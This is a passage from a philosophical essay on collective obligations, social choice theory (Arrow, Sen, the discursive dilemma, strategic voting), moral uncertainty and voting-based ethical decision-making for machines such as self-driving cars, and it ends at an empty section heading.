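
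Estlund does not define this last "ought". It must mean more than that the world would be better if both surgeons operated, since the world would also be better if an earthquake had not happened, and an earthquake wrongs nobody. Unlike an earthquake, the surgeons could have prevented the death and knew how, which may be enough to make the case a moral one. But the patient's family will want to know whom to be angry with, and a plural requirement alone does not identify anyone.

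### Duties to organise and to be willing

An individualist thinks they should be angry with Slice and with Patch. He can point out that only individuals act on duties, and that individual duties to prepare cover most of what a collective obligation would require. Passengers, for example, should shout for help, and someone who lives by a dangerous river should perhaps learn who else nearby can swim. Frank Hindriks describes a "duty to join forces", which requires people who cannot prevent a harm alone to approach others and try to mobilise them. He thinks the group can then bear a responsibility of its own, however. Held's claim that the passers-by should have organised themselves is also easier to accept if it means that each should have tried to organise the other two.

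In the surgeons' case, this means that Slice should have phoned Patch that morning. If Slice could have persuaded Patch, she failed to meet an obligation, and the third claim is false. But suppose each would have refused whatever the other said, and no other surgeon was available. Phoning would then have been as useless as cutting, and the same puzzle would arise about the phone call.

The individualist can still reasonably reply that each surgeon ought to be willing to operate if the other comes. Neither is willing, and Slice's unwillingness is a fault whatever Patch does. Under Regan's theory, both are at fault because people must be ready to cooperate. Someone may object that unwillingness alone doesn't wrong a patient. If snow had closed every road to the hospital, Slice would have been just as unwilling, but she would not have wronged the patient. Feinberg's example of drink-driving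 suggests an answer. Many people drive home drunk and arrive safely, but one hits somebody. Only that driver is guilty of injuring someone, though he may be no worse than the others. Slice's fault might likewise count as a wrong to the patient only on a day when he needed her.

Another variation supports this account. Suppose both surgeons are eager to operate, but a false message has convinced each that the other is ill. They stay away and the patient dies. Most people would call this a terrible accident and would not say that the surgeons had wronged him. Estlund's plural requirement is unmet in both cases, but here neither surgeon is unwilling. Individual duties can therefore explain much about cases of bad will, if they include duties about attitudes as well as acts. They explain less about what the two willing surgeons should have achieved together, which logicians have tried to make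 precise.

### A logic of group obligation

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation and permission. In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), John Horty combined it with a logic of agency, so that one can reason about what an individual or a group ought to "see to". Tamminga and Hindriks build on his work. Their test for obligations, adapted here to outcomes with numerical values, works as follows:

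1. List every combination of acts open to the people involved, and score each combination by one moral code.
2. Choose an individual or a group. One of its actions dominates another if it does at least as well whatever everyone else does, and better in at least one case.
3. Its optimal actions are those that none of its other actions dominates.
4. It ought to see to it that something happens if all its optimal actions guarantee that it happens.

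For Slice, cutting is worth more than golfing if Patch stitches (10 against 1) but less if Patch doesn't (0 against 2). Neither option dominates, so both are optimal and Slice has no obligation to choose either. The same is true of Patch. When we apply the test to the pair, there are no outsiders to consider, and cutting and stitching together is worth more than any other combination, so the pair ought to operate. For the same reason, the pair with two buttons, Whiff and Poof, ought to press them, although neither pressing nor refraining dominates for either individual.

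This result depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the scale for scoring outcomes is fine enough. Tamminga and Hindriks score every outcome as either ideal or not. If only the operation counted as ideal, cutting would dominate golfing for Slice, because an agonising death would score no worse than a painless one. She would then have an individual obligation to cut even when Patch is golfing, which would be dreadful because the patient would die in agony.

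The dominance test also takes no account of what people expect of each other. With the values in the table, cutting has the higher expected value if Slice thinks there is more than a 2 in 11 chance, about 18 per cent, that Patch will stitch. If she knows that Patch won't come, she ought not to cut. The dominance test gives her no obligation either way in any of these situations. It also covers only a single moment and a single moral code, so it leaves out the phone call that morning and any disagreement between the surgeons about how bad each outcome is.

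Tamminga and Hindriks count any set of people as a group, and any combination of their acts as something the group can do. A nurse in Leeds and a fisherman in Peru who have never heard of each other therefore count as a group. Their logic cannot be used to settle whether strangers have collective obligations, because it assigns such obligations to strangers from the outset.

### Whether group obligations reduce to individual ones

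The logic does help to settle whether statements about a group's obligations are equivalent to statements about its members' obligations. Tamminga and Hindriks argue that they are not, even if a group is nothing more than a set of individuals. In the surgeons example, the pair has an obligation although neither surgeon has one. Members can also have obligations that the group does not. Suppose someone is drowning, and Angela could save him by swimming out or Bob by taking a boat. Acting dominates for each of them, so each ought to act, but the pair only needs to ensure that at least one of them does.

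Tamminga and Hindriks connect the two levels with member obligations, which people have once their group has adopted a plan. In a variant of the case, Angela and Bob will save the swimmer only if they both swim or both use the boat. If they have agreed to swim, Angela's member obligation is to swim, though as an individual she would have done equally well to head for the boat. The plan "both swim or both take the boat" is useless, because one of them could follow it by swimming and the other by running to the boat. A good plan must be what Tamminga and Hindriks call closed, meaning that any combination of the acts it permits is one of the best things the group can do. If a group has adopted a closed plan and fails, at least one member has departed from the plan. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf study in more detail when a publicly adopted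 plan succeeds in coordinating people.

An individualist will say that member obligations are still obligations of individuals. Tamminga and Hindriks reply that nobody can work out what those obligations are without first working out what the group ought to do. Member obligations are also not equivalent to the group's obligation. If the plan is to swim and both Angela and Bob take the boat instead, the group has met its obligation, but neither member has met theirs.

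Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte (2021), in *An impossibility result on methodological individualism*, prove a more general point about an established logic that can describe every combination of the actions, omissions, abilities and obligations of finitely many individuals. This logic cannot express the statement that a group of two or more is performing a morally admissible group action. An individualist could ask for a richer language, but it would have to compare the results of the surgeons' combined choices. Adding only obligations that depend on what others do would not be enough, because the surgeons fulfil all of theirs by golfing.

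An individualist can make that comparison too. Lewis, who called collective responsibility "barbarous", could accept all these theorems and still insist that only two people are to blame. The proofs are evidence that a list of separate individual obligations leaves out something about what people ought to do together. Tamminga and Hindriks don't need an extra moral agent, and the proofs give no reason to believe in one.

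### Shares and defaults

Suppose any three of the five subway passengers could hold the attacker safely, but if fewer than three tried, they would be hurt. A fourth or fifth person would make no difference. There are 10 ways to choose exactly three people, 5 ways to choose four and 1 way to choose all five, so the group has 16 optimal actions. The passengers ought to see to it that at least three of them act. The logic does not determine which three, and people would want to know more before deciding, such as whether one passenger is a police officer, another has a baby with her, or a third was hurt helping someone last week.

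A person can also belong to several groups that need him to do different things. In an example from Tamminga and Hindriks, Angela and Bob could save a drowning man by swimming, while Bob and Charlotte could save him with a motorised dinghy. Angela and Bob ought to swim, but Bob and Charlotte ought not to. The three together have neither obligation, and Bob can learn from the model only that he cannot help both pairs meet their obligations.

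Some of the rules philosophers have proposed for sharing blame might also apply to duties. Feinberg and Larry May favour shares in proportion to each person's contribution. Michael Zimmerman disagrees. If several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, he holds each of them fully responsible. If responsibility shrank with each person's contribution, they could reduce their guilt by inviting more people to push. It can make sense for each person to owe less money as more people share a cost, but each person's duty to make sure that a drowning man gets help should not shrink just because the beach is crowded, or everyone might leave him to the others.

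The model also does not specify what members owe when somebody defaults. If Angela and Bob have agreed to swim but Bob runs for the boat, Angela's member obligation under the plan is still to swim, even though the man will drown if she does. She obviously ought to follow Bob. Enoch (2018) argues in *Against Utopianism* that one person's failure can change another's duty. If a lifeguard is on duty, a bystander may not have to jump in to save someone, but she has to if she knows the lifeguard will not. Someone else's failure can also remove a duty. A professor may be obliged to accept a refereeing request and write the report on time, but if his assistant answers the request for him and knows he will never finish the report, she should decline.

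In Enoch's view, it matters to the bystander only that the lifeguard won't jump, not that the lifeguard is breaking a duty. Liam Murphy has argued, against this kind of position, that the duty to help others should not demand more of a person just because other people do less than their share. His principle is attractive when half the donors to a charity appeal break their pledges, since those who paid can complain that they now have to make up for those who didn't. It is much less attractive when a man is drowning, since he has done nothing to lose his claim to help. If Slice changes her mind and drives to the hospital while Patch is still playing golf, she ought not to cut, but she should start looking for someone else who can stitch.

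## Combining several moral judgements into one decision

On Christian List and Philip Pettit's account, a hospital can have duties of its own only if it has procedures for reaching judgements. If it asks its drugs committee to choose a policy on the experimental antibiotic and the members disagree, the committee needs an aggregation rule to combine their answers into a single decision. Social choice theory is best known for showing that reasonable requirements on such a rule can contradict each other. *Social Choice and Social Theories* argues that many philosophers have been wrong to regard the theory as a technical discipline with little bearing on moral and political questions, because it is a way to test whether people's beliefs about a good society are consistent.

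### Preferences, welfare, judgements and claims

An aggregation rule can combine preferences, welfare levels, judgements or claims. A preference ranks one option above another, on any grounds. A welfare level is how well off someone would be under an option. A judgement answers a question, such as whether a drug works or whether it would be wrong to use it. A claim is something that a particular person is owed, such as a bed that the hospital promised her.

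Preferences are a poor guide to welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who is very poor. Paul would like some of Peter's money, and Peter would like to keep it. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, their preferences about moving money from Peter to Paul would not change. A rule based only on preferences must therefore treat taking from the rich to give to the poor the same as taking from the poor to give to the rich.

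A voting rule that suits interests may not suit judgements. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey show that, when people vote for what benefits them, total utility is highest if each vote is weighted in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose. This rule would be a poor way for a committee to judge whether a drug works. The committee's epidemiologist, who has nothing at stake, would get no weight, while a patient desperate for a cure would get a lot. For questions like this, it makes more sense to give extra weight to the people who are most often right.

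Claims also need their own treatment. Diamond's two patients have equal claims to one dose, so drawing lots between them may be fair, but nobody should draw lots to decide whether the drug is safe.

### The voting cycle

Suppose the committee can give everyone the conventional drug, give everyone the experimental drug, or let each patient choose. The pharmacist wants as few patients as possible to take an unproven drug. The patients' representative wants patients to choose, but if they can't, she wants them all to have a chance of a complete cure. The epidemiologist expects more from the experimental drug, but above all he wants everyone on the same drug, because patients on different drugs may reinfect each other.

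| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Conventional | Patients choose | Experimental |
| Patients' representative | Patients choose | Experimental | Conventional |
| Epidemiologist | Experimental | Conventional | Patients choose |

If they vote on the policies two at a time, the conventional drug beats patient choice by two votes to one, patient choice beats the experimental drug by two to one, and the experimental drug beats the conventional drug by two to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each member has a coherent ranking. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

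A cycle lets the chair choose the result by setting the agenda. If the committee votes on two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the policy that enters last always wins.

Cycles need not be common. If three people rank three options at random, without ties, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6 per cent) produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that cycles become more likely with more voters and more options, if every combination is equally likely. But real preferences are not random, and even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

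### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule for combining rankings could do better than majority voting. He set five conditions, which in their modern form are roughly these:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a collective ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. This is the weak Pareto principle.
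- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Voting on pairs of options fails only the second.

The independence condition is probably the most disputed. Many familiar voting methods violate it, including the Borda count, in which voters give points to options according to their rank. Suppose three members rank four drugs, A, B, C and D, giving four points to their first choice, three to their second, and so on. One member ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first member moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 points to 9, although nobody has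 changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

Arrow defended the condition partly by arguing that nobody can observe people's preferences about unavailable options. Gerry Mackie objects that the condition also excludes preferences about available ones. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, it would require the collective ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot. This is a good objection. If someone ranks two other drugs between A and B, that may be evidence that she thinks A is much better than B, and it isn't obvious why a committee should ignore it.

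Relaxing the ban on cycles is less promising. Allan Gibbard considered rules whose strict preferences never cycle but which allow A to tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C. He found that if such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, there is a group that always gets its way when its members agree, and each member can veto any strict preference that goes against her own. A dictatorship is the case where this group has only one member.

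Arrow's theorem implies that whoever chooses a rule for three or more options has to give up at least one of its conditions, or let people report more than a ranking. The political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that it makes no sense to speak of government by the will of the people. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem does not imply that every vote produces a contradiction.

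### Comparing people's welfare

Arrow let his rules use only rankings because he thought it meaningless to compare one person's utility with another's. In 1970, Amartya Sen extended the framework by replacing each person's ranking with numbers for their welfare. He found that the impossibility remains even if we measure each person's welfare more exactly. We might know, for example, that Ruth, a doctor choosing between night rotas, would gain twice as much from one change as from another. To escape the impossibility, we have to be able to compare her welfare with other people's.

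Even limited comparisons between people are enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Comparing levels of welfare lets us use maximin, and comparing gains and losses lets us add them up. If we can tell only whether each person is above or below some fixed level, such as a poverty line, we can rank options by how many people are below it and have one named person break ties. All three rules satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions. Rawls favoured maximin and Harsanyi favoured adding up gains and losses, but both rules avoid Arrow's result because they compare people's welfare.

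Comparisons of people's welfare depend on what counts as welfare. If it is the satisfaction of desires, a person who is content with cheap food may be as well off as someone who is satisfied only by caviar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it is fair to treat them as equally well off. Comparing people's incomes or opportunities raises fewer moral difficulties.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose instead that voters grade each option and that the median grade become the collective grade. An option with the grades A, B, B, E and E gets a B. This method also satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions, and late in his life Arrow acknowledged that his framework had left such methods out. But voters must mean the same thing by a grade. If one member of the committee calls any small risk "unacceptable" and another reserves the word for likely deaths, the grades provide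 no more information than rankings would, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

Richer information about welfare would help a medical director decide which policy is best for her patients, but it would not help her combine her advisers' moral judgements. If the pharmacist among them holds his view more passionately, that does not make it more likely to be right.

### A liberty that conflicts with unanimity

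Sen argued in 1970 that the weak Pareto principle, which looks like the safest of Arrow's conditions, conflicts with even a very small amount of personal liberty. In his example, two men called Lewd and Prude face a decision about who, if anyone, should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

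Suppose each man's preference decides how his reading the book ranks against nobody reading it. Lewd wants to read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude does not, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the weak Pareto principle "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it". This completes a cycle, so every outcome ranks below another. Sen proved that any rule that respects unanimity and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each produces such cycles for some possible preferences.

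One response is to give less weight to preferences about other people's private affairs. Lewd and Prude agree only because each cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. If a right to choose one's own books is a claim rather than a preference, a rule designed for combining preferences may be the wrong way to handle it.

Other writers, including Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, object that Sen's condition misrepresents rights. One could instead say that Lewd's right lets him decide whether to read the book but gives him no power over how society ranks the outcomes. If each man exercises this right, Lewd will read the book and Prude won't. This involves no contradiction, but both men would have preferred Prude to read it instead. Like Parfit's parents, who each help their own child, they end up with a result that is worse by their own standards.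 Redefining rights in this way therefore doesn't remove the conflict between liberty and unanimity.

### A committee that accepts the reasons and rejects the conclusion

Suppose three members of a hospital committee must decide whether to give a sedated patient a risky treatment. They agree that treating her is right if it will help and she consented, and wrong otherwise. But the evidence about the treatment is mixed, and it is unclear whether something she said before sedation amounted to consent.

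| Member | Will it help? | Does she consent? | Is it right to treat her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmacist | Yes | No | No |
| Patients' representative | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each member is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it accepts both of the premises that make treatment right and rejects treatment. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986, using the example of a three-judge court deciding whether someone is liable for breach of contract.

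Unlike Condorcet's cycle, the problem does not need three options, since every question here has a yes-or-no answer. It arises because the questions are logically connected. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that changing the size of the majority or the way of counting will not solve it in general. In a case like this one, they showed that no rule can do all of the following:

1. accept any combination of consistent judgements from the members;
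2. give every member the same influence;
3. decide each question only by what members think about that question, using the same method for all of them;
4. always produce a consistent set of judgements that answers every question.

A committee can avoid inconsistency by voting on the premises and drawing its conclusion from the results. This gives up the third condition, because the members' own views about whether to treat the patient no longer count directly. The committee can then give its reasons and apply them consistently to the next patient. But it will treat this patient even though two of its three members think that is wrong.

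Alternatively, the committee can vote only on whether to treat her. The decision then follows what most members think should happen, but the committee has no collective view on the premises, contrary to the fourth condition. If her family asks why it refused, it cannot say that the treatment wouldn't help or that she didn't consent, because most members reject each of those explanations. A committee that has to justify its decisions in public therefore has a good reason to vote on premises, although avoiding a mistake about consent may matter more to it than being able to explain its decision.

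### Voting against one's own opinion

These rules combine what people report, which may differ from what they think. In the Borda count with four drugs, the member who preferred A to B could make A win by falsely ranking B last. Voters have known about this trick for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the medieval writers Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended the same method, wanted voters to swear to tell the truth and to strip themselves of all sins before voting. Borda reportedly told critics that his scheme was intended for honest people.

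Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that changing the rule cannot remove the problem. If a rule always selects exactly one winner, accepts any combination of rankings, and allows at least three options to win, someone can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. The only exception is a rule under which one particular person always gets the best outcome by her own ranking.

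The theorem does not show how often people will misreport their preferences. To do so successfully, a voter needs to know a lot about how others will vote, and under some rules it is very hard to compute which false ranking would help. If other voters see what she is doing, they may misreport too. Some tactical voting is also fairly innocent, as when Nader supporters voted for Gore in 2000 to help a candidate they preferred to Bush.

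Voting on premises creates a similar temptation. The pharmacist believes the treatment will help but the patient has not consented. If he says it won't help, the majority on that premise changes and the committee will not treat her, which he thinks is right. He has no such incentive if the committee votes only on whether to treat.

Even people who want only the correct decision may have a reason to vote against their own judgement. Suppose a jury can convict only if all twelve members agree, and one juror has slight doubts about the defendant's guilt. Her vote makes a difference only if the other eleven vote to convict. If they are voting sincerely, their eleven votes are strong evidence of guilt, perhaps strong enough to outweigh her doubts. But if all the jurors reason this way, their votes no longer reveal what each juror thought of the evidence.

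### What discussion can repair

The drugs committee might discuss the antibiotic before voting. Suppose the epidemiologist learns that the hospital can keep patients on different drugs in separate buildings. He now ranks letting patients choose second instead of last, below the experimental drug and above the conventional one. Patient choice then beats each of the other policies by two votes to one. This removes the cycle, even though the three members still have different first choices.

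Their rankings are now single-peaked. The policies can be placed on a line, from conventional to patient choice to experimental, according to how many patients would take the new drug, and each member likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. The epidemiologist's old ranking was not single-peaked because he preferred both the conventional and experimental policies to patient choice. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of people have single-peaked rankings along the same line, majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side of her as on the other. Hervé Moulin later showed that voting rules of this kind also give people no incentive to misreport their rankings, as long as all the rankings are single-peaked.

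Some evidence suggests that discussion has this effect in practice. List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) used deliberative opinion polls, which record participants' preferences before and after they discuss an issue in groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the results as consistent with the idea that discussion makes preferences more single-peaked, but says that more empirical work is needed. Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello have criticised the underlying theory that discussion leads people who disagree about the options to agree about what the issue is. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) find that many voting rules select the same winners if preferences fit a suitably restricted model.

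Discussion helps most when people disagree because they have different information, as the epidemiologist did. It may help less when policies differ in several ways that matter, such as cost, risk and respect for consent. Such policies may not fit on a single line, and people may find it harder to place them on one as they understand these differences better. Removing a cycle also doesn't show that the winning policy is morally acceptable. A committee can have single-peaked preferences about how many patients to deceive, and the winning policy may still involve deceiving some of them.

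### Whether a vote can make a decision right

The obvious philosophical objection to aggregating moral judgements is that the number of people who hold an opinion does not make it true. If seven of a committee's twelve members vote to test a drug on patients without telling them, the test is still wrong, as it would be if all twelve voted for it.

Rawls's distinction between kinds of procedure helps explain this objection's force. If people make a series of fair bets, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, because there is no other standard for what each of them should have. A criminal trial has a separate standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, so even a carefully run trial can reach the wrong verdict. Votes on moral questions seem more like trials than bets. But the objection leaves open how a group should decide when its members disagree about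 what is right, and defenders of voting have answered that question in several ways.

The reply from fairness relies on a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. When there are two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to votes. The last condition means that an option never does worse when someone switches to it, and a single switch breaks a tie. The theorem is a strong argument for majority rule when there is no reason to favour either option. But juries often need a large majority to convict, because the law presumes innocence. A hospital committee could similarly require more than a bare majority before it treats someone who may not have consented.

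David Estlund has pointed out that tossing a coin is also fair. If fairness between the members were all that mattered, the committee could toss a coin instead of voting. Most people would object that a coin takes no account of the members' reasons, which suggests that they value voting partly because they expect it to produce better decisions.

Condorcet's jury theorem supports this expectation under certain conditions. Suppose a question has a correct answer, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right, and the voters' judgements are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784), and a majority of eleven about 92 per cent. But if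 each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is less reliable than a single voter, and larger groups do even worse. For example, if each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time.

Independence here means that, given the correct answer, one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. Eleven members who all copy the same expert are no more reliable than the expert. If they all rely on one misleading clinical trial, adding members will not help. Discussion can make a group more reliable because people share information, but it can also make the group less reliable because they may start to follow the most confident speaker. Franz Dietrich has argued that even if voters are both competent and independent, nobody can have evidence for both assumptions at once.

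The theorem is harder to apply to moral questions, even for someone who thinks such questions have correct answers. Moral questions have no equivalent of a confession or a later clinical trial to show how often people are right. People in the same society also tend to share moral blind spots, as slave-owning societies did, so their errors are not independent, and on some questions most of them may do worse than chance.

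The theorem does help with the choice between voting on premises and voting on the conclusion. Suppose that three members are each 70 per cent reliable on each premise, and that all their judgements are independent. If the treatment would help and the patient has consented, a committee that votes on premises will approve it about 61 per cent of the time (0.784 × 0.784), and one that votes on the conclusion about 49 per cent of the time. If the treatment would help but the patient has not consented, voting on premises leads to wrongful treatment about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for voting on the conclusion. So if treating someone without consent is much worse than failing to treat someone who wanted it, a small committee may do better to vote on the conclusion. In a large committee, voting on premises is almost always correct. Voting on the conclusion becomes less likely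 to approve the right treatments as the committee grows, because each member has only a 49 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of accepting both premises.

Those who reply by appealing to legitimacy accept that the majority may be wrong, but deny that members may therefore ignore its decision. Jeremy Waldron argues that people who disagree about justice still need common policies, and that majority voting respects them by giving each person's view equal weight. A member who imposes her own policy after losing the vote treats her judgement as worth more than everyone else's. Estlund thinks that a procedure must also be reasonably good at finding the right answer, and he compares democratic decisions with jury verdicts. A jailer who thinks a prisoner is innocent should not normally free him if he was convicted in a fair trial. Wolff would object that the jailer is still responsible for what he does.

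Legitimacy has limits, since no vote could oblige a doctor to take part in the secret drug test. An outvoted member need not believe that a legitimate decision is right, and can go on arguing for a different one.

### One person and several moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct faces a similar problem alone. She can treat the theories as voters and weight each one's vote by her confidence in it, which philosophers call her credence. A common proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory assigns every act a choiceworthiness, a number for the strength of the moral reasons in its favour. She then chooses the act with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by her credence in each theory, just as expected utility is an average of utilities weighted by probabilities.

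*Accounting for Context* illustrates the method with a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. The robot can save either the insulin in one room, which could save many diabetics if a military blockade continues, or an unconscious patient in another. Suppose its credence is 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory. Utilitarianism gives saving the insulin a score of 1 and saving the patient 0, while the deontological theory gives them 0 and 3. The insulin's total is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the patient's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot should save the patient.

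The result depends on whether the two theories' numbers are on the same scale. If the deontological scores were a third as large, the patient's total would be 0.4 and the robot should save the insulin. This is another form of the problem of comparing different people's utilities, and it may be harder to solve because theories have no feelings or incomes to compare. A theory with very large numbers can also dominate the decision. If an act scores −1,000 under one theory, that theory lowers the act's total by 10 even if the agent has only 1 per cent confidence in the theory.

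Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply when moral values take the place of voters. On her view, a moral value can rank two options in only one way, whereas a person can change her mind about which is better, so it would be inappropriate to require a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings.

*Accounting for Context* then argues that credences should depend on the circumstances. Utilitarianism requires predictions, so a robot with little time or computing power should perhaps give it less weight. But if the robot adjusts the weights separately for each act, it can violate the weak Pareto principle. In the paper's example, the robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, on which one follows moral rules where they apply and otherwise calculates consequences. Both theories give the insulin room a higher score.

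| | Insulin room | Patient's room |
|---|---|---|
| Score from act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Score from two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Total with the original weights (0.6 and 0.4) | **2.2** | 1.2 |
| Adjusted weights | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Total with the adjusted weights | 2.2 | **2.61** |

The robot's calculations are unreliable, so it multiplies a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever the score depends on them, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Both scores for the insulin room depend on calculation, so rescaling restores the original weights. For the patient's room, two-level utilitarianism's score comes from a simple rule about saving lives, so it keeps its full weight of 0.4, while act utilitarianism's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.06. After rescaling, these become about 0.87 and 0.13. The robot then saves the patient, although both theories rank saving the insulin higher.

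The paper does not regard this as a defect and compares it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a data set reverses in the whole. In the paper's account of a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, every department admitted a higher proportion of its female applicants than of its male applicants. The university as a whole still admitted a higher proportion of male applicants, because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

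The comparison with Berkeley may count against the method, because the figures for each department there were a better guide to whether departments were favouring men than the overall figure was. If the theories are like the departments, the robot should trust their separate rankings and save the insulin.

A better defence is that the theories agree only because of an unreliable forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, and suggests that such unanimity is a bad reason to let them fight. But if the forecast is the problem, the robot can lower the scores that depend on it and leave the weights alone. Suppose the blockade has only an even chance of lasting, and saving the insulin is worth nothing if it ends. The scores for the insulin room fall to 0.5 and 2. Two-level utilitarianism now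 ranks the patient's room higher, by 3 to 2, so the theories no longer agree. With the original weights, the totals are 1.1 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient, so the robot still saves the patient, but without going against a unanimous ranking.

The paper also uses credences to represent the proportion of people who support each theory, which makes the adjustment harder to justify. One person may decide to trust utilitarian calculations less in an emergency without treating any theory unfairly. But if 60 per cent of a population are act utilitarians, reducing their weight to 13 per cent when the robot evaluates one of the rooms gives them much less influence than their share of the population would. They could reasonably ask who made that decision and whether they had a vote in it.

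## Machines that serve several stakeholders

In 2016, Greene and colleagues considered machines that share decisions with people, such as a diagnosis system that has to agree on a treatment with doctors and a patient. In the simplest design, each party ranks the options and a voting rule picks one. Such a machine could follow its rule perfectly and still do wrong, because a rule that only combines preferences cannot reject an immoral option that most parties prefer.

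Greene and colleagues asked whether ethical principles should limit the options or count as the preferences of a "dummy agent" added to the group. Suppose a hospital's machine takes votes from the pharmacist, the epidemiologist and the patients' representative, and adds a fourth vote for the principle that nobody gets an untested drug without consent. The three people can then outvote the principle. If the principle is a constraint instead, the machine removes the forbidden options before the vote, but it will also withhold the drug from an unconscious patient who has no other hope. Greene and colleagues proposed combining strict constraints with softer ones that good consequences may override. They also proposed capping the probability that the machine breaks a principle, which brings back the difficulties with thresholds from the examples of the marksman and the two skiers.

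Voting theory also usually assumes a short list of options and a complete ranking from every voter. A hospital timetable with 20 yes-or-no choices has more than a million versions, too many for anyone to rank, and people may find some of them impossible to compare. Even a simple rule such as "don't lie" requires a machine to recognise which statements would be lies. Greene and colleagues thought this might take something like general intelligence.

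### Learning how people would vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a working system for one narrow kind of choice. Their data came from the Moral Machine website, which shows each visitor 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the visitor must choose which of two groups it kills. The data included 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.

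The system describes each outcome by 23 features, such as how many people die, who they are, and whether they were crossing legally. It then takes three steps:

1. For each voter, it estimates a weight for every feature. The weighted sum of an outcome's features is that voter's average utility for the outcome, and the model assumes that her actual choices vary randomly around it.
2. It averages the weights of all the voters.
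3. When a car faces a dilemma, it selects the outcome with the highest utility according to the averaged weights.

The researchers intended the car to use this method only if it had no technical way to avoid the crash and the law did not determine what it should do. They hoped to add ethical principles later, and the vote would then decide only what the principles left open.

They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the last step. If a population's preferences vary randomly around the averaged weights, any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds positively to support will accept the outcome with the highest average utility, at least as a joint winner. But averaging has already removed most of the disagreement by this stage. If 60 voters prefer one outcome by 0.1 in utility and 40 prefer the other by 1, the averaged model favours the second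 outcome by 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.34. Even majority rule, applied to the modelled population, then selects the minority's choice. Voters who answer more consistently also get larger weights, so they have more influence on the average.

In 3,000 test dilemmas with two options each, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a Borda count over the individual voters' models 98.2 per cent of the time. With ten options, the two methods agreed 95.1 per cent of the time. Averaging is therefore a good approximation of a Borda count, but the test did not measure whether the choices were morally right or whether the individual models were accurate. In a simulation with artificial voters, models that learned from 30 comparisons per voter found the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time, but the website's visitors supplied only half as many comparisons each.

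Noothigattu and colleagues asked whether a victim's gender or profession should count. The website included both, but left out probabilities and degrees of harm. Some of the team also worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, to decide which organisations should receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees judged the options. Many of them made as many as 100 comparisons, and the models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. This seems a better use of the method, because these voters knew the work and were affected by the results.

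### The voting rule inside pooled feedback

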